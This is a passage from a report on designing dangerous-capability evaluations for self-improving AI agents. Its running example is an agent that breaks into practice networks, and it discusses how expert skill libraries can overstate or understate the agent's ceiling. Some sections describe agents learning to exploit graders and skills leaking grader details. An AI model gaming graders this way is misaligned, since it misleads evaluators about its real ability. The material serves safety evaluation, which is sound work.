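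Both studies show that agents can keep learning over a stream of tasks, but neither compared the agents' stores with experts' skills, so the studies don't show that agents would overtake a red team this way. KEEL also started each family with an empty store, so it did not test whether the lessons would help with a different kind of work.

### Why attack tasks may suit self-improvement

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a dangerous capability. It asks how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent with a small computing budget and no outside help, including from stronger models or new sources of information. The agent ran on an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave it eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor and scored it on 36 capture-the-flag puzzles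 from a competition for high-school students.

Within that budget, the agent's success rate rose by more than 40% relative to where it started. A 40% relative increase would, for example, raise a success rate from 50% to 70%. The puzzles were easy, the model is now old, and the study did not measure the effect of an agent's saved notes separately. Some of its methods gave the agent more attempts, and others changed its instructions, workflow or weights. But every improvement came from the agent's own attempts and their results, without an expert library.

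Wei and colleagues argue that cybersecurity suits this kind of improvement for two technical reasons. Success is usually obvious, because the agent either obtains the hidden information or does not. In many tasks, an attacker can also work on a private copy of a program and restore it after each failure. A successful attack can also pay for a lot of computing.

A little arithmetic shows why the two technical conditions matter together. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of solving a task in any one attempt, and that each attempt starts from the same point and is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

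```
1 − (1 − 0.05)^n
```

which is about 34% for eight attempts and 92% for fifty. A clear signal tells the agent which attempt succeeded, so it can save that method and use it next time. Without the signal, it would have fifty different methods and no good way to choose between them. Without the fresh start, an early failure could spoil the later attempts, and the agent couldn't tell whether a better result came from its method or from a change in the target.

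By the same arithmetic, an agent with no chance of success will never produce anything to save, however many times it tries. This is roughly what happened to MUSE-Autoskill on its 28 unsolved tasks. SkillEvolver overcame this on some tasks by deliberately trying different plans and by reading the tests when it was stuck. Partial credit would also help, since the agent could learn from attempts that nearly worked.

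An attacker often can't start afresh against a live target, because the target may react to a failed attempt or keep a record of it. Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker then has to improve as much as possible elsewhere before trying the real target once. SkillEvolver's agents practised this way, on one version of a task before using the skill on another. Other dangerous work gives agents less opportunity to practise. For example, an agent that plans a laboratory experiment gets no reliable result until somebody carries it out.

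### What the experts' score would have missed

If SkillsBench had tested a dangerous capability, an evaluator might have reported the score agents reached with expert-written skills as the highest they could reach. Agents would have exceeded that score by 4 points in Skill∞, 13 in SkillEvolver and 18 in CoEvoSkills. SkillEvolver needed only eight practice attempts per task, far fewer than an agent might make in months of use.

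An expert library alone is therefore not a safe upper bound on what an agent could learn when it can check its own work. Before relying on one, an evaluator needs to know whether the deployed agent would have a clear success signal and a way to start again. An agent that a company uses to find weaknesses in copies of the company's software would have both. For an agent with neither, existing evidence suggests that experts write better libraries, though that evidence comes from ordinary work and from agents that had only a few rounds to improve.

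## How can a curated library credit an agent with too much?

An expert can also write a better library than the agent could write for itself, and the curated score then overstates what the agent could achieve alone. This can happen in three ways, illustrated here with a harmless example, the agent that checks supplier invoices.

Experts may write down answers to the test, for example that the March invoice in the test folder is 40 euros too high. They may also write down knowledge the agent couldn't have acquired. If the finance director told staff by telephone never to query differences under five euros, the agent can't learn this unless a file mentions it or someone corrects its reports. Finally, experts may pick out what matters from material the agent already has. For example, the agent might have the accounting software's 900-page manual, while the skill contains only the page about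 credit notes.

An evaluator should always delete test answers from the library. Outside knowledge needs to be deleted only if the agent couldn't have acquired it, which takes more work to establish. The expert's choice of what to include is the hardest to correct for, because the agent could have read every sentence in the skill, so there is nothing to delete.

### Answers to the test

SkillsBench has the most detailed rules against leaked answers. Li and colleagues do not allow skills to contain file names, paths, identifiers, constants or other values specific to the task. They also ban exact command sequences that solve the task, references to particular test cases, and expected outputs. Contributors must write their skills independently of the benchmark's tasks. An AI agent scans every submission for leaks, and human reviewers then check whether the skill would be useful for similar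 tasks elsewhere.

Some hints about the grading got through anyway. Zhang and Long describe a task of finding how far an earthquake was from the edge of a tectonic plate. The grader accepts only answers within 0.01 km of its own, which depends on a specific map projection (a way of flattening the globe). The task doesn't mention the projection, but the skill does. Zhang and Long ran the grader on three answers for the same earthquake. It accepted the one that used this projection, 3,878 km, and rejected the distance measured along the surface of the globe, 3,553 km. An agent that understood the geography but hadn't read the skill would have failed.

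Another task requires a spreadsheet with formulas, but the grader reads only the results stored in the file. Zhang and Long gave it two workbooks with the same formulas in all 143 formula cells. The workbook with stored results passed all six tests, while the one without them passed only three. The accompanying skill includes an instruction to recalculate before saving. This is sensible advice for any spreadsheet, and Zhang and Long don't suggest that anyone wrote it for the grader, but part of its value here came from how the grader reads files.

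*SkillRevise* (2026) includes a manual audit for this kind of leak. While revising a skill, the system may look at task instructions, records of attempts and the verifier's feedback. Auditors then check that the finished skill contains no answers, hidden facts about the verifier or shortcuts that would work only once. A red team has to watch its agent fail on a practice network to improve the library, so it will learn details of that network. It could likewise use those details during revision, then check that the finished library doesn't contain them.

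Reading the library won't catch everything, so the evaluator also needs held-out tasks, which the library's authors have never seen. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, ran six methods of writing skills automatically on six benchmarks, froze each finished skill, and tested it on new tasks of the same kind. Of the 36 skills, 21 had improved the agent's score on the training tasks. Only five of those kept the whole gain on the new tasks, while 13 kept part of it and three kept none.

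One of the methods began with a rule to create a summary file when the task required one. In the ninth round it changed the rule to always create one, which raised the score by 5 points on the training tasks but lowered it by 5 on new tasks. An earlier edit, which added general checks of files and row counts, gained only 2.5 points in training but 10 on the new tasks. A language model that read the finished skills ranked pairs of them in the same order as the test results 86% of the time, but it was poor at predicting the effects of single edits, and predicted that both of these would do harm.

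The problem doesn't arise everywhere, and Zhong and colleagues saw no sign of it in SkillLearnBench. A red team still has little reason to skip the check, which it can do by writing its library against one set of practice networks, freezing it, and reporting the score from another set.

### Is it the content, or just more text?

A library also makes the prompt longer, and some of its effect might come from the added length alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't rule this out, since they didn't compare the library with irrelevant text of the same length.

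Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCenter*, built a library of 216,938 skills and tested four models on programming and data tasks under several conditions. In the placebo condition, the model received three irrelevant skills of about the same length as the real ones. In the keyword condition, it received the three skills whose titles best matched the task. In the oracle condition, which they used only on tasks the models couldn't solve unaided, the model received the one skill it needed.

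| Model | Ordinary tasks, no skills | Ordinary tasks, placebo | Invented rules, oracle | Research details, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 98% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 84% | 72% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 93% | 91% | 100% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 93% | 99% | 61% |

On ordinary tasks, the placebo never measurably raised the pass rate, and it lowered Haiku's by three points. Skills found by keyword did no better than the placebo. The models could already do this work, so the extra text could only distract them.

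The "invented rules" tasks depended on arbitrary conventions that appeared only in the skill, such as a made-up checksum. The "research details" tasks asked for facts such as the exact dose of a reagent in a particular study, and 18 real skills from the library contained the answers. Without the right skill, every model scored 0% on both kinds of task, with or without the placebo. So the gains in the last two columns came from the content of the skills.

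These are also extreme examples of overshoot. Sonnet's rise from 0% to 99% on invented rules shows that it can apply a rule it has just read, but with no feedback it could not have discovered the rule itself. The models answered in a single attempt and didn't work as agents, so the effects may not be as large on long tasks. A red team can still easily copy the placebo by installing a library of the same length about processing invoices and running the hacking test with it. If the score rises, the evaluator shouldn't attribute the whole effect of the real library to expertise.

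### Knowledge the model would not have written

To find items in a library that an agent might not be able to produce by itself, an evaluator can start with what the model would write without help. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (November 2026) provides a way to measure this. In its main experiment, six models each rewrote the expert skills from SkillsBench thirty times in a row. Each time, the model received only the latest version of the skill, a one-sentence topic, and an instruction to find problems and improve the skill. It ran no tasks and got no feedback. Each model then worked as an agent with the skills it had rewritten, and the average pass rate was 14.6 points lower than with the originals.

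To find out what the skills had lost, the researchers gave each model the one-sentence topic of a skill and had it write ten skills of its own without seeing the expert's. They divided the expert's skill into items, such as paragraphs, list entries and blocks of code, and a language model judged how many of the ten self-written skills made the same point as each item. An item that appeared in none of the ten counted as outside the model's prior. Across the six models and three benchmarks, 23.1% of those items survived thirty rounds of rewriting, compared with 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten.

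The researchers then put lost items back to see which ones mattered. On SkillsBench, restoring the items outside the prior recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points, and restoring the others recovered 4.4. With two of the models, they also deleted up to a quarter of the text from the original skills. The pass rate fell by 4.6 points when they deleted items outside the prior and rose by 0.6 points when they deleted the same number of words from the other items. The rise could easily be chance because each task ran only once.

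This gives companies that want useful skills a reason to protect what experts know and models don't. It is also a warning to safety evaluators, because the items that raise the score most are the ones the agent is least likely to think of by itself.

### Sorting a red team's library item by item

A red team can apply the same procedure to its own library. For each skill, the tested model writes ten of its own from the topic alone, and a judge counts how many of them contain each item in the experts' version. Items that turn up in the model's own skills can stay, because the agent would probably have written them. The rest need a further check. With invented numbers, part of the invoice library might come out like this:

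| Item in the experts' skill | Own skills that contain it | Could the agent find it by working? | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply quantity by unit price | 10 of 10 | Already knows it | Yes |
| Look for a credit note before reporting an overcharge | 3 of 10 | Already knows it | Yes |
| This supplier prints discounts on the last page | 0 of 10 | Yes, after a few invoices | Yes |
| Ignore differences under five euros (agreed by telephone) | 0 of 10 | No | No |

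Ten samples seem to be enough to sort most items. When the researchers had one model write thirty more skills on each topic, items missing from the first ten appeared in 1.1% of the new skills, while items present in all ten appeared in 95.1%. A second judge put 89% of items in the same class as the first judge did. However, much material is left to check, because 42% to 52% of the items in the SkillsBench skills were outside the prior, depending on the model.

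The sorting also partly carries over from one model to another. When an item was outside one model's prior, it was outside another's 82% of the time, compared with 48% if the two had been unrelated. An evaluator could use an earlier sorting as a first guess for a new model, but would still have to redo the sorting for that model.

The method shows only what a model writes unprompted, not what it would learn by trying, as the third row of the table illustrates. If an evaluator deleted everything outside the prior, the library would contain roughly what the agent knew on its first day, and the test would no longer measure what it could learn over months of use. The agents that overtook SkillsBench's experts did so by practising, and much of what they learned was missing from their first drafts.

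So items outside the prior need a second test that gives the agent its full accumulation budget and a chance to find them. The evaluator starts several copies of the agent with empty stores, lets them work, and checks whether they save the item or something equivalent. The test doesn't always require dangerous practice. For example, if the item is that a certain server drops connections after 90 seconds, the evaluator can set up such a server with nothing on it worth attacking.

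A few failed searches are weak evidence that agents would rarely find an item. If none of 20 copies finds it, the share of agents that would could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. Lowering that figure to 5% takes 59 copies that all fail. Even then, deleting many unlikely items at once can remove too much. Suppose a library has 100 items and an agent has a 3% chance of finding each, independently of the others. The chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. Deleting all 100 would therefore understate what almost every agent would find, though the items might differ from agent to agent.

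### What experts add by choosing

An agent can have every fact it needs and still not know which ones matter. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* came close to measuring the value of pointing them out. The researchers tagged each item in the expert skills that was outside the model's prior and added a note asking the agent to follow the tagged items as written, but changed nothing else. The average pass rate on SkillsBench rose by 4.8 points, although the skills contained no new knowledge about the tasks. Some of the gain may have come from the note, and a version with randomly placed tags would help separate its effect from that of the tags.

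Expert selection can matter much more when an agent would otherwise have to search for the right skills. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 less and less help on 84 SkillsBench tasks. They used a collection of about 34,000 real skills from public repositories.

| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The experts' skills, with orders to load them all | 55.4% |
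| The experts' skills, free to choose | 51.2% |
| The experts' skills mixed with similar public ones | 43.5% |
| A search of the public collection, with the experts' skills added | 40.1% |
| A search of the public collection only | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

The experts' skills were available in the first four conditions, but the pass rate fell from 55.4% to 40.1% when the agent had to find them, which removed about three-quarters of the gain. *SkillNet* (2026) reports a similar drop, especially on hard tasks, when agents had to search a library of more than 2,000 skills.

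A red team that installs only the relevant skills has done this searching for the agent. The curated score may be less than 15 points too high, because an agent's own store would probably be smaller than the public collection and closer to its work. An agent can also learn from practice which of its notes are worth opening. To estimate the effect, the evaluator can run the test once with the library alone and once with it mixed into the kind of notes an agent would accumulate anyway. If the two scores are close, selecting the skills for the agent contributed little to the curated score.

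Liu and colleagues also think that the experts' skills fit the tasks too closely. In their account of the flood-risk task, one skill explains how to download the water levels, another gives the address of the official flood thresholds, and a third contains code for counting flood days. Together the three skills come close to a full solution, though none of them gives the answer. An agent could have found each piece, but the experts knew which pieces to look for. Li and colleagues describe this task's skill differently, so their summary may not match the files.

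### Counting the help in bits

A single number for how much a library helps would be convenient. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024) used such a number for a human helper. The researchers tested agents on tasks such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet. When an agent couldn't manage alone, an expert picked the best of several next steps it had proposed. The researchers then measured the information in the expert's choices.

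An expert who picks one of N options for an agent gives it log₂ N bits of help, so a choice among eight options gives three bits, and five such choices give 15. If the agent was equally likely to pick any of the eight options each time, its chance of taking the same path alone was 1 in 2^15, or about 1 in 33,000. An agent that needs fewer bits is closer to doing the task by itself.

This expert could choose only among the agent's own ideas. A skill can contain a step that the agent would never have proposed, so its contribution has to be measured by how much more likely it makes success. If p₀ is the chance of success without the item and p₁ the chance with it, the help is

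```
bits = log₂( p₁ / p₀ )
```

An item that raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 is worth about nine bits. Without it, the agent would need about 1,000 attempts on average to succeed once. If the agent can make 5,000 attempts and tell when one has worked, it could probably have learned the item by itself. An item worth 40 bits corresponds to about a trillion attempts, which is more than any realistic budget allows.

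*The Value of a Prompt* (2026) proposes a related measure, in which a prompt's value for a given result is the difficulty of producing the result without the prompt minus the difficulty with it. Difficulty combines how improbable the result is for the model with how much thinking the model does first, so a model can sometimes make up for lacking a hint by thinking longer. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) measures what tools contribute. When a small model had to predict text with every line reversed, a tool that reversed lines saved 2.1 bits per character-sized unit. In a protein task, using a related protein as a template saved 84 bits per sequence, and about a third of that came from adjusting how heavily the system relied on the template. The same information can therefore be more useful when it comes with good advice on when to rely on it.

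The count is hard to apply to a red team's library because the agent's chance of success without the library may be too small to measure. If the agent fails 1,000 times out of 1,000, the evaluator learns that the library supplied many bits of help, but not how many. Two items may also supply the same hint, so the values of separate items don't add up to the value of the library.

The most serious weakness is that bits don't determine how long something takes to learn. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, so knowing the code is worth about 13 bits. A thief may need 10,000 tries if the lock gives no sign until it opens, but 40 are enough if each dial clicks at the right digit. An agent that receives useful error messages is like the thief who hears clicks. Bits could help an evaluator decide which items to investigate first, but the evaluator would still have to let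 the agent search for them.

### What does "by itself" mean with web access?

The finance director's instruction was out of the agent's reach only because the agent couldn't ask about it. An agent that can message staff might learn it by asking. What an agent could learn by itself depends on its access, so the accumulation budget has to specify which websites, databases, people and other models it can consult. In their study of hacking agents, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues ruled out stronger models and new sources of information. That boundary is clear, but a deployed agent with a web browser isn't limited in this way.

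An agent that can download public skills has access to expertise that people have already written down. Li and colleagues counted about two million public skills, including some duplicates because they removed duplicates only within each source. An earlier count, in January 2026, found about 37,000. Roughly a tenth of the category labels in the larger collection were for testing and security. If one of these skills explains how to use a scanning tool, the red team can include the same explanation without giving the agent unfair help, even if a human expert wrote it, as long as the agent could find and use it itself.

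A good skill is hard to find among the many public ones. Li and colleagues gave public skills an average of 6.2 out of 12 for quality, compared with 10.1 for the skills in their benchmark. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude scored only three points higher when it searched the public collection than when it had no skills, and two weaker models did slightly worse than with none. But those agents each had only a single task to work on. Over several months, an agent could try many public skills, keep the ones that worked, and adapt them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks without expert skills of its own, Claude's pass rate rose from 57.7% to 65.5% when it searched for public skills and rewrote them to fit the task.

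Web access also affects the test of what a model would write unprompted. Some of the models in the rewriting study could search the web while they wrote their ten skills. When the researchers turned off web search for one model on a set of medical calculations, its skills were less like the experts'. An evaluator should therefore give the model the same web access in this test as the agent will have in use. The evaluator should also record the date of the test, because a method that only a few specialists know today may be in a public skill next month and would then belong in the library.

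A library for testing misuse by skilled people should contain whatever those people know, so most of these corrections would be mistakes. It must leave out only the answers to the test, because attackers wouldn't have them for a real target.

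## How would a red team build and calibrate a curated starting state?

Nobody appears to have run the whole procedure described here, though researchers have tried most of its parts separately. The parts come from rules that evaluators already follow, methods for improving skill libraries on ordinary work, and basic statistics. A red team that combined them to test a dangerous capability would have to find out whether they work together. The example is again the imagined agent that tries to break into practice networks, with a danger line at 50%.

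### Write down the claim before the library

*Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, lists four things to decide before designing any test: what the result will be used to decide, how the harm could come about, which abilities it would take, and what level of ability would be a concern. A curated starting state needs a fifth decision, the accumulation budget. For the imagined agent, the full claim might be "this model, in this harness, will break into fewer than 50% of small company networks after practising on 300 tasks, with pass-or-fail feedback and no web access".

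The evaluator should also write down in advance how to decide whether the agent could have found an item by itself. Otherwise, a developer who sees a score of 58% could keep declaring items out of reach until the score drops below 50%. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for registering an AI evaluation before running it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. Researchers following it choose a baseline and a type of analysis, and run a small pilot study before the main experiment. In a library test, the pilot could show with little effort that the agent never opens the main skill. AISI's researchers also report techniques that failed, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat them. A red team has another reason to report the libraries it tried and rejected, which is that readers can then see how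 hard it searched for a better one.

### Keep the test networks out of sight

*Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI testing bodies, builds on AISI's protocol. It recommends splitting the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. The document formally excludes tests of agents from its scope but says that many of its practices apply to them.

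Those percentages are a rule of thumb and may leave too few test tasks to support a safety claim. With 80 practice networks, holding back 25% would leave only 20 for testing. An evaluator who needs a precise estimate of the ceiling might hold back 40 and give the red team the other 40.

Two networks with the same weakness and different names also belong on the same side of the split. *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (2026) handled this by grouping near-duplicate tasks before the experiment. It made six variants of each kind of task and assigned two in advance to learning, one to checking revised skills and three to the final test. It also kept four of its 15 kinds of task out of the learning stage.

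Scores on the development tasks can be misleading. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), one method of automatically improving an agent's harness raised the development score from 51.1% to 57.8%, but the score on held-out tasks stayed at 38.0%. Another method scored 58.9% on the development tasks and reached 50.0% on the held-out tasks. A red team that saw only the development scores would have thought the two methods about equally good.

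### Give every arm the same large token budget

An arm is one version of the test, in which the agent starts with a particular store. The evaluator compares several arms, and the comparison is fair only if the agent has the same token limit in each.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests with budgets of up to 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. To show how this could affect a safety decision, AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which works out to about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. At that rate, an arm with twice the tokens would score about five points higher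 even if its library had no effect.

Longer attacks show the same pattern. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks, including a company network that takes 32 steps to break into. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

Reading the skills in a library uses tokens, but it may save an agent hours of trial and error. An expert library could look very valuable at a small token budget because the agent without one runs out of tokens while still exploring, though with a larger budget that agent might find the same route unaided. The evaluator therefore needs to compare agents with and without the library at several budgets, including the largest one a deployed agent could plausibly have.

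McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that all ten models tested on 71 short hacking puzzles from the AI Security Institute (AISI) were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI treats a score as a lower bound if performance is still rising with compute. It is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra compute still lets models reach harder tasks. If scores in an arm with a library are still rising when the test stops, the evaluator hasn't found a ceiling even for that library.

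Irregular suggests another way to choose a budget, based on the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this cost falls at first, then rises when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. An evaluator looking for a maximum has to set a budget above the one with the lowest cost per success, since an attacker or an agent might pay more per success to get a few more.

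The arms also need the same rules for feedback and repeated attempts. On a set of difficult academic questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit more than one answer added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they were not. If only the arm with the expert library received such feedback, the evaluator would attribute the effect of the feedback to the library.

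### Write the library and label every item

The red team writes its library while watching the agent work on the development networks. Li and colleagues found that short, procedural skills helped more than exhaustive documentation, so the red team should begin with brief instructions and add detail where the agent gets stuck.

Each item needs a label saying where it came from. In the harmless invoice library, a label might look like this:

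```
Item: This supplier prints discounts on the last page
Written by: expert B
Agent could learn it from: practice invoices 2 and 5
Found by the agent's own runs: 14 of 20
Class: findable
```

Existing systems keep records of this kind. Fan and colleagues' KEEL system requires every claim in a skill to cite the checks, evidence and agent actions that support it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) argues that a memory should also carry a record of its later updates and the decisions it influenced. In *Not All Skills Help* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues gave their five hand-written templates a prefix to distinguish them from skills the agent had learned.

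The red team can filter the library by label to make a version with only findable content. But the labels must stay accurate as agents edit the library. If an agent reads an expert's secret about a router and then writes a new skill that relies on it, the skill looks like the agent's own work. A cautious rule is to treat everything an agent writes after reading the full library as potentially dependent on outside knowledge.

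### Test the items and prune

The red team then has to find the items that do harm. Removing one item at a time and rerunning the test would take too long for a large library. Wang, Zhou and colleagues instead drew 12 random selections, each including about 40% of the skills, and ran every selection on 15 development tasks (180 runs). For each skill, they compared the success rate of the runs that included it with that of the runs that did not.

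The original library, which another method had generated from an agent's experience, lowered GPT-5.1's score on the harder test set from 52.5% to 49.9%. Repairing the library, adding the hand-written templates and hiding the skills likely to hurt on each task raised the score to 66.4%. In a separate breakdown on the easier test set, hiding skills task by task contributed the most.

They also report that over 90% of the skills helped on some tasks and hurt on others. That figure is less convincing, because each estimate of a skill's effect on a task comes from only 12 runs, and its standard error can reach 29 percentage points. With 15 such estimates per skill, chance alone could produce the mix of gains and losses they counted. Averaging over all 15 tasks reduces the standard error to at most about 7.5 points, which is small enough to detect an item that does a lot of damage but not one that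 lowers performance by two points.

Deleting a skill or memory on weak evidence is risky, since one that looks harmful after a few unlucky runs may be the one the agent needs in a real attack. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes a skill as harmful only when the upper end of the confidence interval for its usefulness is below zero. *Selm* (2026) tests a revised library on separate tasks with the same model and harness, and keeps it only if the score improves. It moves retired skills to a "graveyard" so that they can't come back under the same name. A red team could also keep a graveyard and retest the retired skills when a new model is released.

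### Let the agent revise the library

Agents that practised with their skills often ended up with better skills than experts had written, so the red team should let the agent practise with its library and revise it over several rounds. The loop in SkillEvolver is a reasonable model. Fresh agents try each draft, and an automatic test scores the results.

The team should do this twice, once starting from the full library and once from the findable version. If the team had the agent revise only the full library and then filtered out the experts' secrets, some of the revisions could still depend on those secrets.

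Choosing the better of two draft skills is hard. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested how well common selection methods could do this with a fixed pool of skills for command-line tasks. None did better than chance. One trial run per task picked the better skill 49.7% of the time, and language models acting as judges did so 45–49% of the time. Better skills did exist, because when Zeng and colleagues picked the best of 100 skills for each of ten tasks, the success rate was about three points higher than luck alone would explain.

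So few trials reveal little about which draft is better. Suppose one draft gives the agent a 45% chance of success and another gives it 48%. If the red team keeps the higher scorer and breaks ties with a coin toss, it picks the better draft only about 58% of the time after 20 trials of each, and about 73% of the time after 200. The red team can improve its odds by making larger changes between drafts. It can also count how many steps of an attack the agent completes, which distinguishes drafts better than pass or fail. The final test should still count only complete successes, because the claim is about those.

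Revising the library can also teach the agent to exploit the grader. Zeng and colleagues examined large gains that earlier papers had reported for self-improving agents, and found that a single sentence added to the original prompt typically reproduced 90% of the gain. The sentence usually told the agent to use an answer format that the grader rewarded. After they repaired the graders, the median gain dropped from 17.6 points to 0.8. An evaluator should therefore read the revised library for such tricks, repair any fault in the grader, and score all the arms again.

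### Freeze it

Before the final test, the red team hands over the finished files and makes no more changes. The evaluator records the exact versions of the model, harness, prompt and library. *MECA* (2026) describes an agent that proposes mathematical conjectures. Its system automates part of this work by checking at startup that every required skill file is present and that no unregistered one is active. Without such a check, an agent could begin the "empty" arm with a note left over from an earlier run.

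During the test, the evaluator discards whatever the agent saves, so that the 200th trial tests the same library as the first.

### A ladder of six arms

A single score from the full library can't show where the agent's ability came from. Six arms can separate the main contributions:

- **Empty store.** The agent starts with nothing saved.
- **Irrelevant text.** This is the placebo, a library of the same length about processing invoices.
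- **Own stores.** Twenty copies of the agent start with nothing, practise on 300 tasks each and save what they like. The evaluator freezes and tests each of the 20 stores.
- **Best own store, edited by experts.** The experts may correct, shorten and rearrange the best of these stores. They may add facts only if those facts appear in the records of that agent's own runs.
- **Findable library.** This is the red team's library, limited to content that the agent could have found within its budget.
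- **Full library.** This contains everything the experts know, apart from answers to the test.

The third arm requires the agent to practise the dangerous task. Evaluators already have sealed networks for practising hacking. For work with dangerous pathogens, they would have to use a harmless stand-in, and the ladder would then calibrate the library only for the stand-in.

All six arms should use the same version of the model, preferably one that doesn't refuse. For the imagined agent, the results might be:

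| Arm | Score | Change | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty store | 20% | | |
| Irrelevant text | 20% | 0 | The effect of having more text |
| Own stores | median 31%, best 41% | +11 median, +21 best | What the agent learns from its own work |
| Best own store, edited | 45% | +4 from the best | What experts add by correcting and arranging |
| Findable library | 47% | +2 | What the experts found that this agent had missed |
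| Full library | 58% | +11 | Knowledge the agent could not have acquired |

The agent's own stores need an extra check, because the best score among them may be partly luck. If all 20 had a true score of 31% and the evaluator tested each one 200 times, the highest score would still be about 37% on average. The evaluator should therefore retest the leading stores with new trials and report only the second result. Suppose that 41% is the result of such a retest.

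The findable library scores six points above the best store the agent built, which is consistent with using the library as an upper bound. The edited store scores nearly as high as the library, although the experts started from quite different material. If the edited store had scored 52%, it would have shown that the red team had missed something the agent could find. The team would then have had to add the missing material to its library and test the library again.

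The relevant score for self-teaching is 47%. The full library's score of 58% is above the danger line, so the developer can't use this test to argue that the agent is harmless when used by experts who know what the red team knows.

### Is 47% below 50%?

An evaluator who runs the findable library 200 times and sees 94 successes has measured 47%, but the true rate could be higher. A one-sided 95% upper limit gives a value that the true rate is unlikely to exceed. For an observed rate p and n independent trials, it is approximately

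```
upper limit = p + 1.645 × √( p(1 − p) / n )
```

With a score of 47% over 200 trials, the upper limit is about 53%. Because that limit is above the 50% threshold, the agent does not pass, even though its score is below the threshold. At the same score, about 750 trials would bring the limit down to 50%.

Even with 750 trials, the evaluator would clear the threshold only about half the time. If the true rate is 47%, the measured rate will be higher than that by chance in roughly half of all tests, and the limit will then be over 50%. For an 80% chance of clearing the threshold, the evaluator would need about 1,700 trials.

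These numbers assume independent trials, and repeated runs on the same network aren't independent if the claim is about company networks in general. Suppose the 200 trials consist of ten runs on each of 20 networks, and 30% of the variation in results comes from differences between the networks. The trials then carry about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the upper limit is 58%. Spreading 750 trials over the same 20 networks lowers it only to about 57%. The evaluator needs more networks, which is a good reason to hold back more than a quarter of the tasks. *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* similarly did not count its 135 ordinary test results per condition as independent samples.

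The smaller steps of the ladder are even harder to measure. With 200 trials per arm, the difference between two arms has a standard error of about five points, so the changes of four and two points could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a true two-point difference would take nearly 10,000 trials per arm. The 11-point change from outside knowledge is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real.

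### What the agent's own runs can prove

None of the 20 own stores scored above 47%, but up to 14% of all possible runs might still do so, by the same arithmetic as for failed searches for a single item. If a share q of all possible runs would produce a better store, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

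| Own runs, none above the curated score | Share that could still exceed it | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | $100,000 |
| 59 | 5% | $295,000 |
| 299 | 1% | $1.5 million |
| 5,990 | 0.05% | $30 million |

The target T was the score that an agent's own store stays at or below 95% of the time, so showing that the library reaches T takes 59 runs without an exception. The last row is for a developer who deploys 100 separate agents and wants at most about a 5% chance that any of them exceeds the bound.

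If one of the first 20 runs beats the library, the limit rises to about 22%. The red team should then add what that agent discovered to the library and test the improved version against new runs. It can't count the old runs, because it used them to improve the library.

The runs must be independent for this arithmetic to hold. In *EvoSpatial* (2026), for example, which tests agents that save skills and tools for spatial puzzles, each of the three runs started from a new copy of the initial library, with nothing carried over and the questions in a different order. *EvoSpatial* tested the reuse of a fixed library separately.

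Published work gives mixed evidence on how much such runs differ. Zeng and colleagues separated real differences between the finished prompts, skills and other products from noise in measuring them. The real differences had a standard deviation of anywhere from 0 to 12.3 points, depending on the method, model and tasks. Other experiments found steadier results:

- *Evolve as a Team* (2026) repeated its whole improvement process three times, and the scores had standard deviations of 1.5 to 2.4 points.
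- *MedSkill-E²* (2026) also repeated its process three times, and each time its revised medical skills beat those from a simpler rewriting method by 9 to 11.5 points.
- *PAST-Bench* (2026) ran two self-improving personal assistants three times each. Their overall scores averaged 0.66 out of 1, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.06.

Three runs are enough to show that a method usually works, but they provide very little evidence about how well the best agent in a hundred would perform. Even if none of the three beats a library, as many as 63% of future runs might.

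An evaluator could extrapolate from 20 runs by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve, but this assumption is least reliable for rare, extreme scores. Under it, a median of 31% and a maximum of 41% suggest a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. Only about one run in 700 would then score above 47%, which is three standard deviations above the median. But one agent might discover a technique that opens a whole class of networks and score far above the rest, and an evaluator could not foresee this from 20 ordinary runs.

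### What the procedure would cost

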